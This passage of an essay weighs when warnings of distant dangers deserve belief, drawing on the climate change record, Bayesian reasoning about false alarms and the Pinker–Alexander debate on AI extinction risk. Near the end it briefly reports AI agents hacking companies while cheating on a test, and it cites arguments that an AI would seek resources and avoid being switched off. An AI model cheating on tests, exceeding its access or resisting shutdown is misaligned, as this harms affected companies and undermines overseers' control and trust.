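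Even private answers may not reveal a settled belief. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 AI researchers in which the forecast for when machines would probably be able to do every job was 121 years away, but only 44 years away among researchers asked about every task instead. He thinks they had no real estimate and gave whatever answer seemed socially acceptable. Commenters on his essay suggested that the first group had already given dates for several particular jobs, and may have put "all jobs" much later to be consistent.

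Surveys would also miss people who have avoided thinking about the question. PauseAI quotes Yoshua Bengio on why he took so long to worry about AI: "I didn't want to think too much about it". He said it was hard to accept that his life's work might be dangerous, and suspected that others felt the same. Before he changed his mind, he could have honestly told an anonymous survey that he wasn't worried. A better test for people like him would be to ask them again after they had studied the arguments on both sides in private.

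## What happened to warnings about climate change

Scientists have been warning governments about climate change for nearly fifty years. These warnings have a longer record of measurements and opinion polls than any others about a distant danger, so they are the best case for testing whether laboratory explanations also apply outside the laboratory.

### From 1979 to 2026

In 1979 the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how strong the case for global warming was. Nine scientists, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), usually called the Charney report, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the Earth by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The scientists looked for any overlooked effect that could make the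 warming negligible and found none. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the same best estimate, 3°C, in 2021.

Charney's group also saw why people might respond too late. The oceans could absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades, and by the time people noticed it, much more would be unavoidable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw the work, wrote that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

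In June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that the warming had begun. Hansen (1988) explained in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* that the Earth was about 0.4°C warmer than its 1950–1980 average. Natural variation had only a 1% chance of producing that much warming, so he was 99% confident that the trend was real. He gave no percentage for his further conclusion that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate, and he said that nobody could blame it for a particular drought. Many people heard a simpler claim, and twenty years later Craig (2008), in Columbia University's magazine, described him as 99% certain that pollution was warming the Earth and causing droughts and heatwaves.

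Politicians responded within weeks. Members of Congress sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide, and George H. W. Bush, then the Republican candidate for president, promised international action. Governments signed a United Nations climate convention in 1992 and the Paris agreement in 2015. Yet the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which was 334 parts per million in 1979, will reach 427.7 in 2026, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). That is 54% above the level before industrialisation, and more than 60% of the increase has come since the Charney report. Yearly emissions from fossil fuels have roughly doubled since then.

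The Global Carbon Project expects those emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, partly because of the war in Iran. Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026) lists similar small falls in 1974, 1981, 1992, 1998 and 2009, and emissions rose again after each. Total emissions, which include deforestation, are still rising, but their growth slowed to 0.3% a year over the past decade, from 1.7% in the decade before. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in energy demand.

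Governments have responded to the warnings, but they have done far less than they promised. ZDFheute's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026) cites a United Nations estimate that greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall by 18% between 2025 and 2030 to bring warming back to 1.5°C by the end of the century. The measures countries have planned would cut them by 8% at most. The United States has withdrawn from the Paris agreement.

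Most Americans believe the warning. In *Climate Change in the American Mind* (George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, 2026), 68% said that global warming was happening and 16% said it wasn't. *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (Jones, 2026) reports that 44% told Gallup they worried about it "a great deal", close to the record of 46% in 2020. The share was about a third in 1989, when Gallup first asked, and 25% in 2011.

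Many Americans believe the warnings about climate change but rank other problems above it. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2023 which of 21 issues should be top priorities for the president and Congress, climate change came 17th. Only a few per cent mention the environment when Gallup asks them to name the country's most important problem.

### Organised doubt

Some people worked to stop the public believing the warning. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described a small group of American physicists who disputed the evidence on several dangers in turn, including tobacco smoke, acid rain, ozone depletion and global warming. One of them, Frederick Seitz, had run a research programme for a tobacco company. Another, William Nierenberg, had sat on the board that oversaw the Charney report. Oreskes and Conway argued that the group, which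 had close ties to the Cold War weapons programmes, feared government regulation more than pollution. Its members could give people a good reason to wait by persuading them that scientists were still arguing, without having to prove that the planet was safe.

Oil companies had better information than they admitted. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, collected every known forecast of global temperature that ExxonMobil's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, and compared them with what happened. Of the 16 forecasts, 10 (63%) matched the observed trend within the margin of error, or 10 of 12 (83%) if each graph or table counts only once. On average, the company's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as academic and government scientists did.

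Supran and colleagues also gave each forecast a skill score, where 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than assuming temperatures would stay the same. Forecasts from ExxonMobil's models averaged 72%. The forecasts Hansen showed the Senate in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Yet in 2000 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions, and in 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change.

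ExxonMobil denies misleading the public. Five of the 12 documents containing the forecasts were published papers, so the company did not keep all its research secret. Two of the three researchers have also helped plaintiffs who are suing oil companies. But neither fact explains why ExxonMobil's executives said publicly that nobody could make the kind of forecasts its scientists were making.

The effect of this doubt is harder to judge. In a 2017 experiment on about 2,000 Americans, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told some participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. This raised their estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points. The gain disappeared when participants also saw a petition on which thousands of supposed experts denied that humans were causing warming. So doubt can cancel out a true message, at least for a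 few minutes. But it can't fully explain why emissions rose, because they also rose in countries where few people disputed the science. Much of the growth since 1990 came from China and India, where hundreds of millions of people were getting reliable electricity for the first time.

### Scientists who understate

Hansen thought scientists were partly to blame too. In a 2007 paper on what he called scientific reticence, he argued that his colleagues were more worried about rising seas than they would say in print. Scientists lose credibility at once if they raise a false alarm, but they may have retired by the time anyone discovers that they said too little. That year the IPCC projected that seas would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. Readers could easily mistake this for a full forecast, but it left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets because researchers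 couldn't yet model it.

In 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Oreskes and two colleagues reviewed comparisons of past predictions with later observations and concluded that climate scientists had tended to err "on the side of least drama". Sea level had risen faster than the IPCC's central projections, for example, and Arctic sea ice had shrunk faster than most models predicted. They attributed this to the value scientists place on restraint, which makes a dramatic claim look unscientific even when the evidence supports it.

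Not every climate forecast was too low. Forecasts of average temperature have been about right, and Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 predicted too much warming, mostly because he expected greenhouse gases to increase faster than they did. A forecast may also be too low because the model leaves out a process, as with the ice sheets, and not because scientists were timid. Whatever the cause, people who heard the official sea level figures got a milder warning than the evidence later justified. Discounting every scientific warning as alarmist would have made someone's expectations less accurate about the ice and no more accurate about temperature.

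### Party identity

American opinion on climate change now divides sharply by party. In the Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026), 68% of Democrats said climate change was doing at least quite a bit of harm to people in the United States, compared with 22% of Republicans. 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought the federal government was doing too little. UPI (2026) reports that 6% of Republicans told Gallup they worried a great deal about global warming.

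The law professor Dan Kahan argues that ignorance is not the main reason people dismiss the risk of climate change. In 2012 he and his colleagues tested 1,540 Americans on science and arithmetic and asked how serious they considered that risk. People with higher scores were on average slightly less worried, the opposite of what you would expect if ignorance were the main reason. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among people with egalitarian and communal values and with less concern among people who favoured hierarchy and individualism, so the two groups disagreed most at the highest scores.

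Kahan's explanation is that a person's opinion about the climate has no noticeable effect on the climate, but she can lose friends over it. A farmer in a conservative county who campaigns for a carbon tax, for example, may lose customers. It therefore makes sense for her to believe what her neighbours believe, and if she is good with evidence, she will be better at finding reasons to support that belief.

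Kahan and his colleagues could not show that knowledge causes division, because they did not give anyone new knowledge. People who follow science may also follow politics and hear more from their party's leaders. Or they may reason impartially but trust different sources. General distrust of scientists explains only part of the gap. The Los Angeles Times' *The Earth keeps getting hotter* (2026) reports that 65% of Republicans have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, roughly ten times the share who worry a great deal about warming.

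The political division isn't inevitable. Bush made his promise as a Republican. In 2018, Matthew Hornsey and colleagues compared 25 countries and found that conservative views were linked to climate scepticism more strongly and consistently in the United States than in the other 24. But once people identify a warning with one party, repeating the evidence more clearly may do little to persuade the other party's supporters.

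### Limited worry and slow change

The psychologist Elke Weber used learning from experience to explain public calm about the climate. She also proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so concern about one danger leaves less for others. American concern about warming fell after the 2008 financial crisis, which fits this idea, but the recession may not have been the cause. In the same period, many Republican politicians turned against climate policy, and opponents publicised hacked emails that they said showed scientists manipulating data.

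The pandemic was a cleaner test because it gave people a large new worry that had little to do with the climate. In a 2023 paper, Matthew Sisco, Weber and others found that people paid less attention to climate change as COVID-19 spread, but did not become less worried about it. This suggests that the limit is on attention rather than worry, which fits the polls, where worry about climate change is near its record high but its salience remains low.

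People may also get used to the change. In 1995, the biologist Daniel Pauly coined the term "shifting baseline syndrome" to describe how each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, and so failed to notice how much had disappeared over several generations. Frances Moore and colleagues found something similar in more than two billion Twitter posts. People commented on unusual temperatures at first, but stopped finding them remarkable after repeated exposure. Their sense of normal weather seemed to be based on the previous two to eight years. If so, a summer that would have astonished someone in 1979 can seem ordinary to the same person now.

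In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues tested whether the way climate data are presented affects how large the impact seems. They told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where residents skated. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the graphs so that the trend was equally strong in both. On a scale from 1 to 10, the temperature group rated the impact of climate change at 6.6 on average, and the lake group rated it at 7.5. The lake group even thought the temperature had changed more, although they had not seen any temperatures.

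A second experiment, with 398 people, suggested why. The trend was steady in every graph, but 73% of those who saw the lake record thought they saw a point where the pattern changed, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. In a temperature graph, a slow rise is easy to mistake for ordinary ups and downs. In a lake record, a run of frozen winters gives way to a run of thawed ones, which looks like a sudden change. Liu and colleagues found that a statistical model designed to detect such breaks also falsely detected one in the lake data.

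The difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, also appeared when the researchers used real temperatures and freezing records. However, they measured only impressions, and people may care more about skating than about a line on a graph. Campaigners who use such records should also know that the records work partly by creating the illusion of a sudden break, although the winters without ice are real.

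### Whether to picture the worst

Campaigners have also tried describing climate change at its most extreme. Davidson and Kemp (2023), in *Climate catastrophe*, defend this practice, including research into whether warming could cause societies to collapse or humans to die out. Among the critics they list, the climate scientist Michael Mann fears that exaggeration will discredit legitimate warnings, the geographer Mike Hulme that it will make people fatalistic, and the writer Michael Shellenberger that it distracts from practical solutions.

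Davidson and Kemp reply that the critics lump together "doomists," who think catastrophe is close and unavoidable, and "risk realists," who think it is possible and want to prevent it. Only the first view gives people a reason to give up. They also argue that researchers have hardly studied the worst cases. The best-known economic model of climate change can't produce a permanent collapse, because it assumes that workers will keep becoming more productive whatever happens to the climate. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will directly cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse at 1 in 1,000. Davidson and Kemp object that he considered whether all land would become uninhabitable, which leaves out famine, war and other disasters that warming could set off together.

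A team of skilled forecasters put the chance that climate change would contribute to human extinction by 2100 at about 1%, but Davidson and Kemp point out that such forecasters have no proven accuracy beyond about a year. The two don't offer a better estimate, and they doubt that anyone can. This uncertainty is a good reason to study the worst cases, but it doesn't show that they are likely enough to dominate what the public hears.

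For evidence of the effects on the public, they rely mainly on the favourable review by Tannenbaum and colleagues, which dealt mostly with health. The gloomy climate message in the 63-country experiment had mixed results. Polls don't show that catastrophe talk has made people give up. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Democrats who expect the world to do too little to avoid the worst effects of climate change rose from 51% in 2022 to 69% in 2026, yet nearly all of them want the government to do more. Their pessimism may be a reasonable forecast, since the Trump administration was reversing climate policies at the time.

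Mann's worry about credibility has more support. In a 2025 Gallup poll reported by Mahoning Matters, 41% of Americans said the news exaggerated the seriousness of global warming, while 38% said the news understated it. Careful risk realists can also be misunderstood, as Hansen was in 1988, when people took his statement about a temperature trend as a statement about a drought. Davidson and Kemp also warn that leaders may use talk of an emergency to justify undemocratic powers.

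### Why ozone was different

Governments responded much more strongly to the warning about ozone. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland reported that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years later, the same time it took to get from the Charney report to the climate convention of 1992. But the Montreal Protocol required countries to cut production of CFCs, and governments soon tightened it into a ban, whereas the climate convention set no binding limits on emissions.

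| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | One family of chemicals, from a small number of companies | Fuels that supply about four-fifths of the world's energy |
| **Alternatives when governments signed** | In use or in development | Mostly much more expensive |
| **Harm that people feared** | Skin cancer, within their own lifetimes | Many harms, spread over centuries |
| **Visible sign** | A hole over Antarctica, which scientists reported in 1985 | A slow rise in temperature |
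| **Largest companies** | DuPont supported international limits from 1986 | ExxonMobil stressed uncertainty into the 2010s |

The ozone hole is the most popular explanation. It gave people a single dramatic picture, as the lake record did. But scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused the hole when governments signed the treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators had deliberately set it aside. The hole may still have put pressure on the politicians who sent them.

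Cost distinguishes the ozone and climate cases better than organised doubt does, since the CFC industry also disputed the science for about a decade. In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the two treaties and pointed out that, by official estimates, the United States would gain far more than it spent on replacing CFCs, even if no other country joined in. Official estimates for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set limits on emissions, showed the country paying a great deal for a small benefit. DuPont could also expect to sell the replacements for CFCs, while an oil company had no similar product to offer.

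The recent slowdown in emissions also seems to be due to cost. Americans are about as worried about climate change as they were in 2020, but solar panels, batteries and electric cars have become much cheaper. Warnings contributed to this without having to make people much more frightened, because governments that took them seriously, such as Germany's, subsidised solar power when it was expensive and helped to bring its price down.

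### How far the comparison with AI holds

People who warn about AI often cite climate change as the precedent, but the evidence for the two warnings differs. By 1988 Hansen could show a measured rise in temperature that matched the theory's predictions. The contrast is weaker for the earliest climate warnings, because temperature records showed no definitive trend in the late 1970s, according to the National Academies' *Building the Foundation of Climate Science*. Charney's group relied on two decades of measurements showing that carbon dioxide was rising, and on well-tested physics connecting carbon dioxide to heat. Researchers can also measure AI's growing abilities, but they have no equally well-tested theory connecting those abilities to a loss of human control.

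Experts also disagree far more about AI than about climate change. None of the calculations Charney's group examined predicted negligible warming, and the group's range of 1.5 to 4.5°C left little doubt that the climate would change. AI researchers' p(doom) figures range from 0 to 100%. Someone who thinks AI will not cause a catastrophe therefore agrees with some of the specialists, while someone who denies that humans are warming the planet rejects what nearly all climate specialists believe. Explanations such as organised doubt and party loyalty fit climate denial much better than doubt about an AI catastrophe, because climate science has an established finding that they can obscure.

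Oil and AI companies have also behaved differently. ExxonMobil's executives publicly cast doubt on a danger that the company's own scientists were forecasting, while the heads of several AI companies have publicly warned about the dangers of AI. But the public has to work out why a company would keep building something it calls dangerous, and some people conclude that the warning is advertising. Warning of a danger, like denying it, is compatible with selling as much of the product as possible.

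Emissions kept rising even after most Americans accepted the science and governments signed treaties, while fossil fuels were the cheapest source of energy. This part of the climate record applies best to AI. Persuading the public that superintelligence is dangerous could likewise change little if building it still looks very profitable. Cheap solar power eventually made it easier to cut emissions. The nearest equivalent for AI would be systems that provide most of the benefits without the danger, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can build those before the dangerous ones.

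## When it is reasonable to disbelieve a warning

People who doubt a warning are often right, although those who doubted the climate scientists of 1979 were mistaken. Many alarming predictions do not come true, and nobody has the time or money to act on them all. A sensible listener can therefore disbelieve a warning without being biased, frightened or under pressure from friends.

### How much a warning should change someone's mind

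Suppose that only 1% of the dangers people could warn about are real. When a danger is real, somebody speaks up 90% of the time. When it isn't, somebody speaks up anyway 10% of the time. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a danger is real once somebody has warned of it:

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.083

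Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 possible dangers are real, and that people warn about 90 of them. People also warn about 990 of the 9,900 dangers that are not real. Only 90 of the 1,080 warnings are then true, or 1 in 12, so someone who disbelieves every warning will be right 11 times out of 12.

It may still be worth acting on a warning that is probably false. Suppose one in 12 flood warnings is correct, each predicted flood would do $100 million of damage, and a barrier that would prevent the damage costs $3 million. A town that builds a barrier after each of 12 warnings will spend $36 million, $33 million of it on barriers it didn't need, and can expect to avoid $100 million of damage.

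The answer changes as false alarms become more common.

| How often people warn about a danger that isn't real | Chance that a warning is true | Is the barrier worth $3 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 48% | Yes |
| 10% | 8% | Yes |
| 30% | 2.9% | Not quite |
| 50% | 1.8% | No |
| 90% | 1% | No |

If people warn about 90% of real dangers and 90% of unreal ones, a warning is no evidence that the danger is real. False alarms therefore do harm even when nobody acts on them, because they give people a good reason to ignore the next warning.

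The starting figure matters just as much. Someone who thinks that only 1 danger in 10,000 is real should move from 0.01% to 0.09% after the same warning. Two people who trust a warner equally can therefore reach very different estimates, and nobody can look up the right starting figure for AI.

A second warning adds evidence only if it is independent. If another warner has studied the danger separately and is equally reliable, the chance that the danger is real rises from 8% to 45%, but it stays at 8% if the second warner is only repeating the first. Many of the people who warn about AI have read the same papers and worked with one another, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred independent warners would. The same is true of people who offer reassurance.

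The barrier in this example has no side effects, but real precautions often do. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, an essay for the Cato Institute, Cass Sunstein accepted that it makes sense to spend money guarding against a small chance of complete disaster, as governments do with terrorism. He objected to treating precaution as a general rule, because both acting and not acting carry risks. Slowing AI, for instance, might delay new medicines or let a less careful country take the lead.

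### The record of false alarms

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed millions of people in that decade, far fewer than he predicted. The world's death rate fell, and its population has grown from about 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion.

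Jonas's defence, that people prophesy doom to prevent it, doesn't work for Ehrlich. He had said the famines would come despite any crash programme. When his book came out, farmers in India and Pakistan were already growing the high-yielding wheat that helped to prevent those famines, so their prevention can't be credited to the book. In 2009 Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, wrote that its most serious flaw may have been too much optimism about the future.

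The year 2000 computer problem is harder to classify. Estimates of worldwide spending on repairs start at about $300 billion, and very little went wrong on the day. Engineers who worked on the repairs say this was because the repairs succeeded. They had found real faults in testing, and a few still got through. In Sheffield, for example, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received incorrect results from a test for Down's syndrome.

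Sceptics of the Y2K warnings, such as the economist John Quiggin, point to places that prepared less. Italy and South Korea started late and spent little, and many schools and small businesses did nothing, yet few of them had serious trouble. Defenders of the warnings reply that these places depended less on computers, or used software that its makers had already fixed. Most likely, repairs to large systems, such as those of banks, prevented real damage, and much of the other work was unnecessary. If so, the warning was only partly true, and a simple tally of true and false warnings would misclassify it.

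The best-known attempt at such a count appears in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). Most of the report covers true warnings that governments ignored, such as those about lead in petrol. The agency had also wanted to include false alarms in an earlier volume but found none strong enough, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, which lists the year 2000 problem among the candidates for later study.

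For the 2013 report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms. The European Environment Agency says they concluded that only four were false alarms: food irradiation, the sweetener saccharin, the maize disease southern corn leaf blight, and swine flu in the United States. In the swine flu case, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people in 1976 against an epidemic that never came. Hansen and Tickner classed most of the other cases as real risks, undecided, alarms that never led to regulation, or choices between one risk and another. The Nature Institute quotes their conclusion that "fear of false positives is misplaced".

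The review's figure of four out of 88, less than 5%, doesn't measure how often warnings turn out to be false. A critical article from Cambridge Network points out that a case counted as a false alarm only if a government had taken preventive action and scientists were now highly confident that the risk was low. Ehrlich's predicted famines would not qualify unless a government had regulated something because of them. Undecided cases may also turn out to be false alarms. The review began with cases that critics had complained about, so it left out false alarms that everyone forgot, as well as true warnings that nobody disputed. It does show that critics often call a warning false before anyone knows whether it is.

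Tornado warnings are a good test of whether false alarms make people stop listening, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people in an area where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. But when JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for a 2019 paper, the false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter. Most people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

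One study measured deaths, but areas with many false alarms may have other features that make tornadoes deadlier. The other relied on what people said they did, and people may exaggerate how careful they are. Either way, it is tolerable for forecasters to be wrong three times out of four because most people spend only a few minutes in the basement during a false alarm. A false alarm about AI could do far more harm if governments halted the technology for years.

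### Judging the person who gives the warning

People who can't assess a danger can still try to assess the person warning about it. In *Warnings* (2017), the former American officials Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy describe seven experts whose warnings went unheeded before disasters such as Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the 2008 financial crisis. They used these cases to develop the "Cassandra coefficient", a set of questions about the warning, the people who would have to act on it, the person giving it and the critics who reject it. They recommend taking a warner more seriously if, for example, the person is a proven expert, argues from data and feels personally responsible for speaking up. They also applied the questions to people warning about disasters that had not happened, including Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI.

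Some of these questions are more useful for explaining why people ignore a warning than for judging whether it is true. Clarke and Eddy note, for instance, that officials tend to dismiss warnings of a disaster that has never happened before. Officials should know they have this tendency, but because it would also lead them to dismiss a crank, their dismissal doesn't show whether a warning is sound.

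Clarke and Eddy's choice of cases is also a problem, because all seven experts were right. To find out whether a trait is a sign of a true warning, researchers also need to know how common it is among people who give false ones. If 80% of both groups argue from data, a listener can't use that trait to tell them apart. Ehrlich was a Stanford professor who used population statistics and plainly felt a duty to speak. Meredith Whitney, the analyst Clarke and Eddy praise for seeing trouble at Citigroup before the financial crisis, had the same expertise and temperament in December 2010, when she wrongly predicted that American cities and local governments would default on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt.

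The sociologist Allan Mazur used a better design in *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He used decades of later evidence to sort 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, including ones about fluoridation, the pesticide DDT and contraceptive pills, into true and false. He then looked for differences between the two groups that people could have noticed at the start, including who first raised the alarm, what biases its backers had and how the press covered it. With 31 cases the results can only be rough, and he doesn't offer them as a certain guide to newer warnings, but his method is still the right model for a checklist for judging people who give warnings.

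Warnings about AI are hard to judge by the expertise of the people giving them. Hinton and Bengio are about as expert in machine learning as anyone alive, but Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objects that most of the insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields where they imagine it starting. A machine-learning researcher can say how fast AI is improving, but has no special authority on whether an engineered virus could kill everyone. The same article also warns against dismissing the insiders automatically. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, thought the latest warning exaggerated how soon AI would become so dangerous, but found its account of the companies plausible.

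### Whether earlier failures count against this warning

In autumn 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued in public about whether AI could wipe out humanity. Alexander, a psychiatrist who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, had challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that such events reward clever insults, and made his case in writing instead. Alexander replied within days, and Pinker answered at length in November.

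Pinker calls most doom scenarios preposterous, but he doesn't think AI is safe. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, says he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously. He also admits he underestimated what language models would be able to do and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them.

One argument for disbelief is that people have predicted technological doom many times and have always been wrong. Pinker made this argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), with the year 2000 problem as one of his examples. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) traces such fears back further. It says they first gripped the public after the First World War, when nearly every commentator worried that new weapons would destroy civilisation. Fears of nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global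 warming followed, and civilisation is still here. The article grants that people should judge each prediction separately, on its own reasoning.

The argument has two premises, that the earlier predictions failed and that the warning about AI is the same kind of prediction. The first premise is only partly true. Some people who feared another world war correctly expected bombers to attack cities, although civilisation survived. Nuclear war could still happen, so nobody has refuted those who said there was a small chance of it each year.

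Other predictions look like failures because people misread them. The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* recalls a 2018 post shared by the climate activist Greta Thunberg, which people took to mean that the world had until 2023 to solve the problem. When 2023 came, the commentator Charlie Kirk and others pointed out that everyone was still alive. But on that reading, 2023 was the deadline for preventing a disaster that could come later. *AI 2027* may be misread in the same way. In November, Pinker (2026) noted in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that the year *AI 2027* had called most likely was about six weeks away. That was the predicted year for the arrival of AGI. In the passage Pinker quotes, the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030.

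People can look back only on histories in which they survived, so all past predictions of human extinction would have failed however dangerous the world was. Their failure is therefore weaker evidence against current warnings than it seems, but this is not evidence that the warnings are right.

Even at face value, the record doesn't justify complete disbelief. Under Laplace's rule of succession, after *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success next time is 1/(*n* + 2). That is 1 in 12 after ten failed predictions of doom, and about 1% after a hundred. The rule is generous to the warners, because it starts by assuming that any rate of success is as likely as any other. Still, a long run of failures only justifies a low starting estimate, which evidence about AI itself could change, so the second premise is the important one.

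### Whether the warners misunderstand intelligence

Pinker's first objection to the AI scenarios themselves is that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to dull people to clever people, and then through AI to something that knows everything. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and however fast it thinks, it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

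Alexander replies that he needs only the modest claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. He cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. He also mentions a spoof paper from 2017, which argued that size has several dimensions, since a thing can be long but thin, and concluded that no machine could be larger than a human, although a cruise ship clearly is.

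The two men had argued about this before. According to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a 2022 blog post, Pinker was struck more by GPT-3's blunders, and Alexander more by its abilities. GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, but Pinker was doubtful. GPT-4 could do the sum, and in 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

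Alexander's argument is stronger here, because AI has improved across most kinds of mental work at once. But Pinker's point about experiments still holds, because no amount of thinking would tell an AI exactly how a new virus spreads. It would have to run tests or get people to run them, which would take time and might expose it. Alexander also accepts that progress will eventually level off, and says there is no good reason to expect this to happen just below human level. There is also no good reason to expect it at any particular point above human level, and an AI slightly better than the best humans would be much easier to contain than a vastly better one.

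Pinker also objects to the motives that these warnings attribute to AI. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips kills everyone in order to make more of them. According to IT之家, Pinker thinks this confuses intelligence with a wish to dominate and assumes that the system would pursue one goal and ignore everything else. He is right that intelligence doesn't make a system want power, but the warning doesn't depend on that. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal would do better if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* mentions a 2026 incident in which AI agents hacked several companies while trying to cheat on a test. This was much less serious than taking over the world, but the agents did harm without needing any wish for power.

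Pinker would leave such problems to careful safety engineering, with independent oversight and human control. Engineers have made many dangerous technologies safe by studying their failures, which works as long as people can survive those failures. Koçak and colleagues found a similar disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy over how quickly AI's abilities would grow and whether people could recover from its failures.

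Some sceptics object instead that the argument relies on too many uncertain assumptions. Steven Pinker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), complained of people "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) divides the argument into three steps: AI rapidly improves itself, it becomes superintelligent, and its aims turn out to be lethal. If each step has a 50% chance of holding given the earlier ones, there is a 12.5% chance that all three hold. At 20% each, the chance is 0.8%. But a sceptic can make any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. These three steps are also only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, which might not require rapid self-improvement.

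Finally, Pinker distrusts numerical estimates of the chance of extinction. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard, Robbins (2026) quotes him calling them "moods with decimal points". Pinker has some grounds for this, since he cites statements in which Alexander put the chance at one in five and at one in three. But if the probability can't be calculated, nobody can show that it is tiny, and calling a scenario preposterous is also a judgement of probability.

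As Robbins points out, Alexander and Pinker both think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. Alexander also wants an international agreement to slow its development. If the chance of extinction is anywhere near his estimates, that risk could justify a long delay. Pinker, however, thinks talk of doom does not help with the dangers he takes seriously.

### Whether the warnings are promotion

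Other sceptics look at who gains from the warnings. The technology critic Paris Marx argues that people shouldn't trust the industry's account of where its technology is heading. In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball says that AI companies have set the terms of the debate by encouraging a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He adds that insiders who promote AI and insiders who fear it both advertise its power. Emily Bender similarly thought that journalists were deciding too easily who counted as an expert in their news coverage.

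Critics suggest several motives for AI companies' warnings. A company that says its product could kill everyone also implies that the product is very capable. Talk of extinction might distract people from present harms, although experiments on individual readers have found little sign of that. The company might also hope for regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. For instance, if governments required expensive safety licences, only the largest companies could afford them.

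Suppose a company would warn people about its product whether or not it was dangerous. Its warning would then be like those in the last row of the table, where people raise the alarm about real and unreal dangers equally often. A listener should ignore it and keep their earlier estimate of the danger. The company's self-interest is no reason to lower that estimate, so it would be a mistake to conclude from it that AI is safe.

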